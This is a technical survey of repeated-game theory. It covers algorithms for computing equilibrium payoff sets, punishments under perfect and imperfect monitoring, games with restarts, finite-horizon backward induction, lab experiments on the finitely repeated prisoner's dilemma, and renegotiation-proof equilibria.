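In larger games, each pass of the recursive method can multiply the number of corners in the set a computer has to store. Kenneth Judd, Sevin Yeltekin and James Conklin dealt with this in 2003 by enclosing each set in a fixed number of straight edges.

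Abreu and Sannikov (2014), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, found that when players have a public lottery and do not randomise privately, the set of equilibrium payoffs has at most three corners per pair of actions. At each corner, either the players repeat one pair of actions forever, or at least one player is exactly indifferent about deviating in the first round, and each pair of actions can produce only a few such points. Their program discards all other points as it runs. For a Cournot duopoly with 15 output levels per firm, it took 0.34 seconds, while the earlier method took 6 minutes 51 seconds, though the two programs were written in different languages.

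They also worked through a smaller duopoly with unequal firms. The firms earn 16 and 9 if both restrict their output, and 10 and 4 in the stage-game equilibrium. Their best deviations earn them 21 and 13, so the threat of a permanent return to the stage-game equilibrium would sustain restricted output in every round only if δ were at least 5/11, or about 0.45. The computed equilibria sustain restricted output in every round at δ = 0.4. At δ = 0.3 the firms cannot both restrict output in every round, but they can still reach efficient payoffs by moving between three pairs of outputs.

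The problem is harder with three or more players. *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) gives an example of such a game in which the equilibrium payoff set has infinitely many corners.

Finding one equilibrium is easier than finding all of them. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) notes that in 2005 Michael Littman and Peter Stone published a method for two-player games whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Their method relies on the folk theorem's threat to hold deviators to their minmax payoffs.

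Christian Borgs and colleagues showed that this shortcut fails with three or more players. Finding a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game is then, in general, as hard as finding one for a two-player game played once, a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. Much of the difficulty lies in working out how two or more punishers who randomise independently can keep another player's payoff low. Halpern, Pass and Seeman replied in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) that the problem becomes tractable if the players have limited computing power, because the punishers can then use encryption to coordinate their random choices in a way the punished player cannot decipher.

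### When the punishment has to fit the offence

Abreu's result that one punishment per player is enough assumes that players move simultaneously in each round. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, showed that the result can fail if some players move after seeing what others have done in the same round.

In their first example, there are two rounds, and the players simply add up their payoffs. In round one, player 1 chooses between three actions:

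- Cooperating gives player 1 −1 and player 2 10.
- A mild deviation gives each player 2.
- A serious deviation allows player 2 to respond at once. If player 2 acquiesces, both get 5. If player 2 retaliates, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 3.

In round two, the players can coordinate on an outcome that gives each of them 5 or one that gives each of them 1, and a public lottery can produce any equal payoff in between. If player 1 cooperates, the players choose the outcome that gives each of them 5, so player 1 gets −1 + 5 = 4 in total.

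Player 1 gains 2 from the mild deviation, so deterring it requires a round-two payoff of at most 2 afterwards. Deterring the serious deviation requires player 2 to retaliate, which lowers player 2's immediate payoff by 2. Player 2 will retaliate only if the round-two payoff is at least 3 after retaliation, compared with 1 after acquiescence. No single continuation payoff can be both at most 2 and at least 3, so the players need a different response to each deviation.

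The other example involves bribes. Player 1 can offer to divide 10 between players 2 and 3, and is deterred only if both refuse. Each will refuse only if doing so later brings them at least the share they were offered. If play after a refusal were the same for every bribe, players 2 and 3 would each have to receive 10, because player 1 might offer the whole amount to either one, but there is only 10 to share. If player 1 instead has to repeat the rejected offer in the next round, and they both accept it then, each gets what they turned down.

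## What players must be able to observe

The folk theorem and all the punishments described so far assume perfect monitoring, meaning that every player sees every past action. The whole group then learns of a deviation at once, knows who deviated, and can start the same punishment in the next round. In real relationships, players often lack some of this information. A firm may notice falling sales without knowing which rival cut its price, and a trader may know who cheated when nobody else in the market does.

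Sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation despite any fixed delay in detecting defection. Suppose that in the running example a defector goes unnoticed for k rounds, and permanent mutual defection follows. The defector gets 3 in each of the k rounds and 1 in every later round, so a player gains nothing by defecting if δ^k ≥ 1/2. The critical discount factor is 0.5 when k is 1, 0.87 when k is 5 and 0.97 when k is 20. Not knowing whom to punish, or whether the others have begun punishing, can undermine cooperation even among very patient players.

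### Actions without the odds

Even under perfect monitoring, players see each other's actions but not the probabilities with which they were chosen. A punisher who is supposed to randomise can therefore secretly favour whichever action gives the higher payoff.

Fudenberg and Maskin adjust the punisher's later reward to prevent this. The group lowers the punisher's aftermath payoff by just enough to cancel what the punisher gained from the higher-payoff action. Take the earlier example with δ = 0.95, four rounds of punishment and an aftermath payoff of 1.5 for punishers. A punisher who chose an action with payoff −1 in all four rounds gets 1.5 afterwards, and one who chose an action with payoff 0 in all four gets 1.27. Both average 1.04 from the start of the punishment, so the punisher is willing to randomise. The reduction shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1, because the players spread it over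 the whole aftermath. If the punisher chooses an action that should have probability zero, everyone sees the deviation, and a new punishment begins.

When two players punish each other at the same time, the adjustment instead changes how long the punishment lasts. If a punisher uses the action that gives them a lower immediate payoff, the players switch with a small probability from mutual punishment to a stage-game equilibrium with a higher payoff.

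### Short records

In the running example, players who remember only the last round can still use the grim trigger. They cooperate if both players cooperated in the last round and defect otherwise, so any defection leads to mutual defection forever. Players need a longer record for a punishment that lasts more than one round and then ends, because players who remember one round cannot tell the first round of mutual defection from the second. With a record of T rounds, they can punish for exactly T rounds by cooperating again once the whole record shows mutual defection.

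More complicated agreements also need longer records. For example, players might repeat a cycle of three rounds of mutual cooperation and one in which player 1 defects alone. They can police this cycle with a four-round record, since any four consecutive rounds should contain exactly one lone defection by player 1 and no other defections. The cycle's payoffs are close to the split of (2.25, 1.5) but do not reach it. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports a general theorem from 2016 that, with enough patience and a long enough finite record, players can get as close as they like to the payoffs that unlimited records would support, provided the punishments do not rely on randomising.

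A player can also build a reputation when partners have short memories. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) studies a patient player who meets a series of short-lived partners, each of whom sees only the last K rounds. The partners think this player may be someone who always takes one particular action. In a natural class of games, the player can then secure at least the payoff from being committed to that action, for any K of at least 1. After the player takes the action for K rounds in a row, the next partner sees only that action. If the partners are certain that they face an ordinary player, some equilibria leave that player with only the minmax payoff.

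### Seeing only the neighbours

In a larger group, some players may see a deviation that others miss. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who see only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to their neighbours. A folk theorem holds for every game that satisfies the usual full-dimensionality condition if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed.

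Three players in a line fail this test. If player 1 defects, only player 2 sees it, and player 3 has to rely on player 2's report. Player 2 might stay silent, or might invent a defection to get the bonus that punishers receive afterwards. In a ring, news can travel in both directions, so no single player controls it. If a player reports a deviation before the news could have reached them, their neighbours can tell that they are lying.

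The messages also let players start the punishment together, even though they hear of the deviation in different rounds. Each message gives the deviator's name and the round of the deviation, so everyone can work out when the reporting ends and the punishment starts. With five players in a ring, reporting takes 14 rounds. If the deviator could gain 1 in every round until then and lose 1 in every round afterwards, as in the running example, the critical discount factor would be about 0.95.

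Players sometimes can't see one another's actions directly. In McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, each player receives a private signal about what the others did and then makes a public announcement. These announcements serve as the shared record. The paper's folk theorem requires that a deviation change the probabilities of the announcements and that deviations by different players change them in different ways. The paper also requires every deviation, including a false announcement, to lower the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount.

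### Noise

Mistakes in the record eventually end cooperation under the grim trigger. If a public record wrongly shows a defection in one round in a hundred, the average payoff in the running example is

1 + (1 − δ)/(1 − 0.99δ).

This is 1.92 at δ = 0.9 but only 1.09 at δ = 0.999. It falls because more patient players give more weight to the distant future, when a mistake will almost certainly have happened. If only one player misreads an action, the two also disagree about whether the punishment has begun, so one cooperates while the other defects.

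Milder punishments reduce the damage, but they may not remove it if players cannot tell from the record who defected. Suppose the players see only a public report after each round. The report is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects, and a bad report lowers both players' later payoffs equally. A defection gains 1 and raises the chance of a bad report by 0.4, so a bad report must lower each player's later payoffs by at least 2.5 to deter it. Bad reports still follow one in ten rounds of mutual cooperation, so each player loses an average of 0.25 a round. They can therefore average at most 1.75 a round at any δ. If a defection raised the chance of a bad report only from 0.1 to 0.2, each player would lose 1 a round, and cooperation would be worth no more than mutual defection.

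Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin published a game of this type in 1986 in which every equilibrium falls short of efficiency by at least a fixed amount, however patient the players are. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) finds a similar gap in an example with noise when players must strictly lose by deviating. Separate signals about each player would help, because later payoffs could then shift from the suspect to the other player instead of falling for both. Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 that a folk theorem holds if the public signals are informative enough to tell deviations apart.

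Players can also wait for more evidence before punishing. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical tests for this. In its games, players see every action correctly but not the probabilities behind it, which creates the same choice between false alarms and missed deviations. Suppose the players agree that player 1 will randomize privately each round, defecting with probability 1/4, while player 2 always cooperates. Player 2 keeps a score that starts at 1. After each round, player 2 multiplies the score by the probability of player 1's action as estimated from earlier rounds, then divides it by the agreed probability. If the score reaches 40, both defect forever.

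- A player 1 who keeps to the agreement has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of ever reaching 40.
- A player 1 who always defects takes the score to 2, 5.3, 16 and 51, so the punishment starts after four rounds.
- A player 1 who defects 30 per cent of the time can go on for about a thousand rounds, but gains only 0.05 a round.

The test's weakness is that it counts the whole history. After a thousand rounds with exactly the agreed share of defections, player 1 could defect more than 70 times in a row before the score reached 40. Capitaine and colleagues therefore prove only that the strategies are an approximate Nash equilibrium against players who use fixed probabilities.

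Their alternative tests each block of rounds separately and ignores earlier blocks, so a player with a good record cannot defect later without risking punishment. The strategies are close to subgame perfect against any kind of deviation, except after a small fraction of histories. However, every block carries a risk of a false alarm, so in an endless game a permanent punishment will eventually start by mistake.

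### Large groups

Noise does more harm as a group grows, because one player's action has less effect on what everybody sees. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, put a number on this. Let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that no player can change the probability of any public signal by more than s. A deviation then lowers the player's expected continuation payoff by at most s. In equilibrium, the gain from deviating in any round can therefore be no larger than

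δs/(1 − δ).

If s is small, players must play close to a stage-game equilibrium in every round. The full theorem uses a slightly more general measure of influence called differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect individuals' data.

Suppose the public signal reveals the actions of 10 people picked at random from a population of 1,000, so s is 0.01. In the running example, a defection gains 1 and payoffs range from 0 to 3, so the gain is a third of the range. If the same ratio holds in this population, no equilibrium can sustain cooperation unless δ is at least 0.97. If the population is 100,000 and the signal still reveals only 10 people's actions, δ would have to be at least 0.9997. Pai and colleagues reach similar conclusions for firms that see only a noisy market price.

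More information can make up for a larger group. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2021) lets the group size N, the discount factor δ and the amount of information K in the public signal vary together. If (1 − δ)N/K grows without limit, the players can do no better than if they nearly ignored the future. If (1 − δ)N log(N)/K shrinks to zero, a folk theorem holds with random audits. The 2026 version considers noise that affects each player independently and finds that cooperation is impossible if the information per person in the signals is much smaller than the discount rate. The underlying trade-off also applies to small groups. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2023) derives a limit on the strength of incentives from discounting, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary in equilibrium.

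### Starting again with a new partner

Punishment is also less effective if the defector can move on to somebody who knows nothing of the past. In the 1990s, Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that cooperation can survive even among strangers who change partners at random every round. Anyone who meets a defector defects from then on, so defection spreads through the population and eventually hurts the person who started it. This depends on everybody responding to incentives. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that cooperation in this setting becomes impossible if some players always take the same action and the number of such players is uncertain in a sufficiently smooth way.

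A different problem arises when players can leave their partners at any time. In the running example, if everyone else uses the grim trigger, a player who defects and then leaves for a new partner after every round gets 3 each time. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, call such players "serial defectors". Their remedy is to start every relationship with a "hazing" period of low payoffs, as part of a planned sequence of actions. If one partner departs from the sequence, the other leaves, and both must begin again with somebody new.

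In the running example, opening rounds of mutual defection deter cheating just as a punishment of the same length does. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and one is never enough. Honest partners also go through these rounds, so at δ = 0.9 a new relationship is worth an average of 1.81, compared with 2 if the partners could trust each other from the start.

The cheapest start sometimes builds trust in steps. Berker and Conitzer give a game in which mutual defection pays each player 4, partial cooperation 5 and full cooperation 8. A defector gets 11 against a partial cooperator and 14 against a full one. For very patient players:

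- Full cooperation after one round of defection fails, because a player could collect 4 and then 14 from each partner, an average of 9.
- Two rounds of defection work, but cost each player 4 + 4 = 8 compared with full cooperation from the start.
- One round of defection followed by one of partial cooperation costs only 4 + 3 = 7. This still exceeds the 6 that a player gains by defecting against a full cooperator.

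Starting with partial cooperation would fail, since a player could take 11 from one new partner after another. Finding the safe start that loses the least payoff is computationally hard in general, though Berker and Conitzer's algorithms were fast on the games they tested. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) shows that both partners can do better still if they take different roles in the sequence, even when the game treats them identically. If a few people may have so much to gain from cheating in the first round that deterring them would require a long hazing period for everyone, Berker and Conitzer suggest that the population might do better to tolerate them.

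## Games with a known last round

Every punishment described so far happens in a later round, so it deters only players who think another round may follow. Suppose instead that the players in the running example know from the start that they will meet exactly ten times. They can work out what to do by *backward induction*, starting from the last round.

1. Nothing follows the tenth round. Defecting pays 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so both defect, whatever happened before.
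2. In the ninth round, both players know that they will defect in the tenth regardless. Cooperating now earns no later reward and defecting brings no later penalty, so both defect.
3. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first.

The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to defect after every history. Each player gets 10 in total instead of the 20 from cooperating throughout. The equilibrium would be the same with a thousand rounds.

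Empty threats don't sustain cooperation either. In any Nash equilibrium, both players defect in the last round and get 1. Because 1 is the minmax payoff, a player who defects one round earlier can still secure 1 in the last round and so loses nothing there. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, extends this kind of argument back to the first round. The argument fails in Modica's game because the harmful action P can push a player below the payoff from mutual defection.

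Always defecting is not the best reply to every strategy. Against a grim trigger player in a ten-round game, cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 9 × 2 + 3 = 21, while always defecting earns 3 + 9 = 12. A player who thinks the other might be using grim trigger therefore has a reason to cooperate for a while.

Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that backward induction can lead to conclusions that look odd. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces a possible competitor in each, one town after another. Fighting is unprofitable in the last town, so the last competitor will enter anyway. The store therefore has no reason to fight in the town before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. This looks odd because fighting the first few competitors seems a sensible way to scare off the rest.

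The argument assumes that three things are common knowledge: when the game ends, that the stage game has a single equilibrium, and that both players have the stated payoffs and maximise them exactly. A fact is common knowledge if each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Relaxing any of these assumptions can make cooperation possible again.

### An uncertain end

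If the relationship continues with probability 0.9 after every round, players never have a known last round to reason back from, and grim trigger sustains cooperation.

Adding a rule that play stops after the hundredth round destroys cooperation, even though the chance of getting that far is about 1 in 34,000. Both players would defect in round 100, so they would defect in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Rasmusen notes that a game that must end by some fixed date is finite even if its exact end is uncertain, because the longest time that could remain shrinks to zero.

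Cooperation can also unravel in a game without a last round. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a cooperator facing a defector gets −3. The chance of another round falls over time towards 1/2 but never reaches it. If a lone defector gets 4, the grim trigger needs this chance to be at least 1/2, so cooperation is always possible. If a lone defector gets 5, the chance must be at least 3/5. It eventually falls below that permanently, after which the players cannot cooperate, and by backward induction they defect from the first round. This happens even if the chance starts close to 1 and falls very slowly.

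A known last round rules out cooperation in the repeated prisoners' dilemma only if the players' knowledge of it is exact as well as shared. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation in a Nash equilibrium.

### Several equilibria in the stage game

If the stage game has more than one equilibrium, players can promise a good one for the last round and threaten a bad one. Ray gives an example with three actions.

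| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **Player 1: D** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: E** | 6, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

(D, D) and (E, E) are both equilibria of the stage game, but (C, C) is not, because a player gains 1 by switching to E. Suppose the players play twice and plan to choose C first, then D if both kept to the plan and E if not. Keeping to the plan earns 5 + 4δ and deviating earns at most 6 + δ, so neither player gains by deviating if δ is at least 1/3. The plan for the second round is credible because it is a stage-game equilibrium either way. With ten rounds and no discounting, the players can play C nine times and then D once, which averages 4.9 per round.

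If the temptation is larger, the players need a longer ending. Suppose a lone E player got 10 instead of 6. A deviator would lose 3 by getting 1 instead of 4 in one final round, which is less than the gain of 5, but would lose 6 over two such rounds.

In 1985 Benoît and Krishna turned this idea into a folk theorem for finitely repeated games. If every player has two stage-game equilibria that pay that player different amounts, then long games with patient players have equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax (or above Wen's effective minmax, where some players have equivalent payoffs). Their later proof divides the game into stretches.

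- For most of the game, the players use the same punishments as in an infinite game.
- Near the end there is no time left for that. After a deviation, the players repeat a stage-game equilibrium and then choose the ending that is worst for the deviator.
- The ending must be long enough to outweigh anything a player could gain in the stretch just before it. The length needed does not grow with the length of the game, so in a long game it hardly affects the average.

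A player can be made to give up a short-term gain even when the other player has nothing at stake in the last round. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (Yang and Rinard, 2023) describes a game in which player 2 always gets 1, while player 1 gets 3 in one equilibrium and 1 in another. If the game is played twice, player 1 can be made to accept 2 instead of 3 in the first round, because taking 3 would reduce player 1's second-round payoff from 3 to 1. The paper gives the exact condition under which two-player finite games allow such play, and an algorithm that checks it. In some games, such play becomes possible only when the number of rounds is very large.

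### A small chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player

The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, so players have no such choice of endings. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) keeps the known last round but assumes player 2 thinks there is a small probability q that player 1 can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise player 1 is an ordinary payoff maximiser.

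In the running example, suppose the players do not discount and count only what they earn above the 1 per round from mutual defection.

1. If player 1 ever departs from tit-for-tat, it becomes common knowledge that player 1 is ordinary. Backward induction then applies, and both earn nothing extra for the rest of the game.
2. With n rounds left, player 2 can cooperate until player 1 defects, and defect from then on. This earns at least qn − 1, because player 2 gets an extra 1 per round from a true tit-for-tat player and loses 1 at most once to an ordinary one. If player 2 has just defected and must first sit through the retaliation, the guarantee is q(n − 1) − 2.
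3. Player 2 can count on at least as much from an ordinary player 1 who imitates tit-for-tat. The imitator's total is never more than 3 below player 2's, so it is at least q(n − 1) − 5.
4. An ordinary player 1 who defects on a cooperator earns at most 2 extra now and nothing later. Cooperating loses at most 1 now and leaves a guarantee of q(n − 2) − 5. Imitation is therefore better as long as n is greater than 8/q + 2.

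When q = 0.01, player 1 imitates tit-for-tat until about 800 rounds from the end, however long the game is. If the equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one player and no worse for the other, neither player defects before about that point. In such an equilibrium of a 10,000-round game, the players cooperate for more than 9,000 rounds.

Kreps and colleagues noted that their bounds are loose. Even if player 1 were certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula would allow defections in the last 11 rounds, although player 2 would defect only in the last one.

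Even if player 2 knows that player 1 is ordinary, player 1 still imitates tit-for-tat when unsure whether player 2 knows. Player 1 hopes to deceive player 2, who plays along because both benefit from the pretence. The same holds with further layers of uncertainty about who knows what, as long as it never becomes common knowledge that player 1 is ordinary.

Other doubts about the opponent support cooperation less reliably. If each player thinks the other might enjoy returning cooperation, there is one equilibrium in which they cooperate until the last few rounds and another in which both always defect. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both always defect.

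Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a probability of commitment, however small, can support almost any payoffs above the minmax in a long enough two-player game, depending on what the players might be committed to. Let each player have a probability q of being committed to the grim trigger. With n rounds left, an ordinary player who cooperates gets at least 2n with probability q, and at least n − 1 otherwise. Defecting gets at most 3 + (n − 1). Cooperating is therefore better if n is greater than 3/q − 1, which is 299 at q = 0.01. If the committed players instead insist on the earlier cycle, in which player 1 defects alone every fourth round, the same reasoning leads to payoffs near (2.25, 1.5).

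Fudenberg and Maskin suggested that one could judge an equilibrium by how plausible the required commitment is. Benoît and Krishna replied that a single type of player supports all the outcomes, because a player who is indifferent between all results is willing to carry out any punishment. The plausibility of the type therefore cannot be used to distinguish between the equilibria. Their proof needs such players only towards the end of the game, which they compared to "senility".

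### Players who settle for nearly the best payoff

Roy Radner proposed in 1980 that players might settle for an average payoff within a small amount, ε, of the best available to them. Suppose both players in the running example use the grim trigger for 100 rounds, without discounting. The best deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 1 in total, or 0.01 per round on average. Players with ε = 0.01 would forgo that gain and cooperate in every round.

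One objection is that a small average can add up to a large total in a long game, so Chou and Geanakoplos limited the total a player is willing to give up. In the running example, a total of 1 is enough for a game of any length, because the players always have at most 1 to gain. But 1 out of a possible 3 is a lot to ignore in the last round.

When players can adjust their actions finely, the gains they must forgo to cooperate can be tiny. Suppose the firms in the earlier two-firm Cournot market don't discount future profits, and each ignores gains of up to 0.0001, less than a thousandth of its cartel profit of 0.125. In the last round, each firm can cut its output from the stage-game equilibrium of 0.333 to about 0.327. A firm could then gain only 0.0001 by cheating, while each earns about 0.002 more than in equilibrium. The threat of losing that 0.002 supports a larger cut in the round before.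 Outputs can be about 0.302 in the second-last round and 0.264 in the third-last, and the firms can sustain the full cartel output of 0.25 in all earlier rounds. Firms that maximised exactly could not sustain any of this cooperation.

### What people do when they know the end

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 students each play 25 ten-round games, changing opponents between games. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs a round and mutual defection paid 10. If only one player defected, the defector got 145 and the cooperator lost 50.

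In the first game, only 2 of 18 pairs cooperated for at least four rounds and then both defected in every round after the first defection. In the last five games, 96 per cent did. The students learned to cooperate before they learned to defect near the end. Selten and Stoecker saw this as evidence against the explanation by Kreps and colleagues, which predicts this pattern from the first game.

The average round in which students intended to defect first then fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, with those who never intended to counted as 11. When the opponent had defected first, Selten and Stoecker had to infer a student's intention from written reasons or reported expectations. Three students never intended to defect first, on principle.

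In Selten and Stoecker's learning model, a player whose opponent defected first, or at the same time, may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. A player who defected first may plan to wait one round longer. In simulations of a very large population, raising the probability of moving earlier after an opponent defected first from 0.264 to 0.265, with the other two probabilities fixed at 0.1 and 0.4, moved planned defections from the last three rounds to the first three. In a small group, the model predicts that cooperation eventually disappears, but Selten and Stoecker did not claim that this would have happened among their students.

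Other experiments seemed to show the opposite trend. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that first defections came later with experience. To find out why, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. Participants in the new experiment played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. Each player got 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the "easy" version a lone defector got 63 and the cooperator 22, while in the "difficult" version they got 87 and 5.

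| Version | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

As participants play more games, they learn to use *threshold strategies*, which cooperate until a chosen round or the first defection, whichever comes first, and then defect. This removes stray early defections and raises cooperation at the start. At the same time, participants choose earlier rounds in which to start defecting. In the easy eight-round games, among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier for every ten games played. An experiment can therefore show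 rising or falling cooperation depending on when it stops.

Embrey and colleagues tested whether people cooperate more in longer games because they cannot reason back through so many steps. They calculated the minimum probability a player must assign to the other using the grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for the grim trigger to do as well as always defecting. In the running example, this is 1/3 for four rounds and 1/9 for ten, because a longer game offers more to gain from cooperation while the risk stays the same. The easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game both require a probability of about 0.41. First-round cooperation in the two was statistically indistinguishable, although the eight-round game needs twice as many steps of reasoning. This suggests that longer games increase cooperation by making it more worthwhile to try.

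To predict how play would continue, they fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation stayed above 80 per cent long after the experiment would have ended, though it was still falling slowly. In the other versions, cooperation soon dropped below 10 per cent. When the simulated players from the easy eight-round version faced the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10 per cent within 50 games, so the payoffs explain the difference better than differences between the participants do. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had found a similar pattern in evolutionary simulations, where cooperation could flourish for long periods before defectors eventually wiped it out.

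In the simulations, removing the most cooperative participants sped up the unravelling only a little, so a few committed cooperators cannot account for most of the cooperation. In the easy eight-round version, many participants waited longer to defect than was best for them, but lost very little by doing so. That fits Radner's idea that people tolerate small losses.

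## When players can renegotiate after a defection

Subgame perfection excludes punishments that one player would refuse to carry out, but it allows punishments that both players would agree to call off. Suppose both use the grim trigger in the running example and player 1 defects. Each then gets 1 in every later round. Neither gains by returning to cooperation alone, because a lone cooperator gets 0. But if they can talk, either could propose overlooking the defection, and both would then get 2.

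Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that such threats are implausible. If both players expect to forgive, a player who defects gains 1 now and loses nothing later, so the threat deters nobody. They also saw an inconsistency in how economists use repeated games. Economists often assume that players will settle on an efficient equilibrium, which suggests that the players discuss it beforehand. But players who can talk before the first round should also be able to talk after a defection, when the game ahead is the same as it was at the start.

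### Weak renegotiation-proofness

A continuation is the play that an equilibrium's strategies prescribe after some history. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another. Grim trigger does not meet this condition, because it gives each player a payoff of 2 after some histories and 1 after others. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium always exists, because permanent mutual defection has only one continuation, but its payoffs may be low.

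For patient players there is a simple test. Take a pair of payoffs v(1) and v(2), both above the minmax. For each player i, look for a pair of punishment actions a(i) such that

x(i) < v(i) and y(j) ≥ v(j).

Here x(i) is the most that player i can get in one round while the other player follows a(i), and y(j) is what the other player, j, gets when both follow a(i). The punishment must hold the offender below their normal payoff even if they resist, and it must leave the other player at least as well off as normal. If such a punishment exists for each player, the payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof when δ is close enough to 1. The players repeat a(i) for some rounds and then return to normal. Ending the punishment early would not make the other player better off, so the two never both want to do it.

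The condition is also necessary if the first inequality is weakened to allow equality. In the continuation that is worst for player 1, player 2 must get at least v(2), or both players would rather return to normal play.

In *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, Günther (2017) found a mistake in the original proof that the condition is sufficient. One step assumes that players who randomise separately can reach payoffs that may require a shared lottery. The published correction, by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), requires slightly stronger conditions. The problem arises only for payoffs that no single round can produce, so it does not affect mutual cooperation.

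### One round of penance

In the running example, players can replace the grim trigger with a penance. A single defection leads to the same play as under Sugden's version of tit-for-tat: the defector cooperates for one round while the other player defects, and then both cooperate again. If the defector refuses the penance, it starts over. If the other player fails to defect during it, that player must do penance next. As under Sugden's rule, a player who defects or refuses the penance gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, so neither deviation is profitable when δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for the grim trigger.

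When the penance begins, the defector expects 0 and then 2 forever, a discounted average of 2δ, while the punisher expects 3 and then 2 forever, a discounted average of 3 − δ. At δ = 0.9, these averages are 1.8 and 2.1. If the defector proposes to skip the penance, the punisher refuses because accepting would lower the punisher's average payoff to 2.

The penance also passes the general test for every other payoff pair in the kite that gives both players more than 1. A player who must cooperate against a defector can get at most 1 by resisting, and the punisher gets 3, which is more than any equilibrium average. Eric van Damme proved that cooperation survives renegotiation at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) generalised the result to other games, where renegotiation usually restricts cooperation more.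 The prisoner's dilemma is unusual because a player can punish by taking the best payoff in the game.

### Games in which renegotiation limits cooperation

Colin has no such option in Aumann's game, where he can punish Rowena's greed only by leaving both of them with nothing. Suppose he acquiesces with probability q and punishes otherwise, and that Rowena can observe q, as Farrell and Maskin assume. Rowena can then get 100q by being greedy, while Colin gets at most 10q. The punishment has to hold Rowena below her normal payoff and give Colin at least his, which is possible only if her normal payoff is more than ten times his.

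The even split of 10 each therefore cannot be sustained under renegotiation at any discount factor, although the 20-round punishment made it subgame-perfect at δ = 0.93. The most equal efficient outcome that can be sustained gives Rowena close to 55 and Colin close to 5.5. They can reach it by alternating between even and greedy divisions.

The two-firm Cournot market is an intermediate case. The stick-and-carrot punishment sustained full collusion at any δ from 0.125 upwards, but neither firm earns anything in the round of flooding, so both would rather skip it. A penance solves this by having the firm that cheated produce nothing for one round while its rival produces 2/3, which earns the rival 2/9 instead of the usual 1/8. The first firm could gain 1/36 by producing during its penance, and the rival could gain 1/36 by cutting back to the monopoly output, but either would then lose 1/8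 in the next round. The penance therefore works if δ/8 ≥ 1/36, or δ ≥ 0.22, which is well below the 0.53 required for the grim trigger.

Very unequal cartels cannot be sustained, however patient the firms are. If one firm normally gets 8/9 of the monopoly profit, it must earn at least that much while punishing the other, so it cannot produce more than 2/3. The other firm can then earn 1/9 of the monopoly profit by resisting, so it will not accept a smaller share in normal times.

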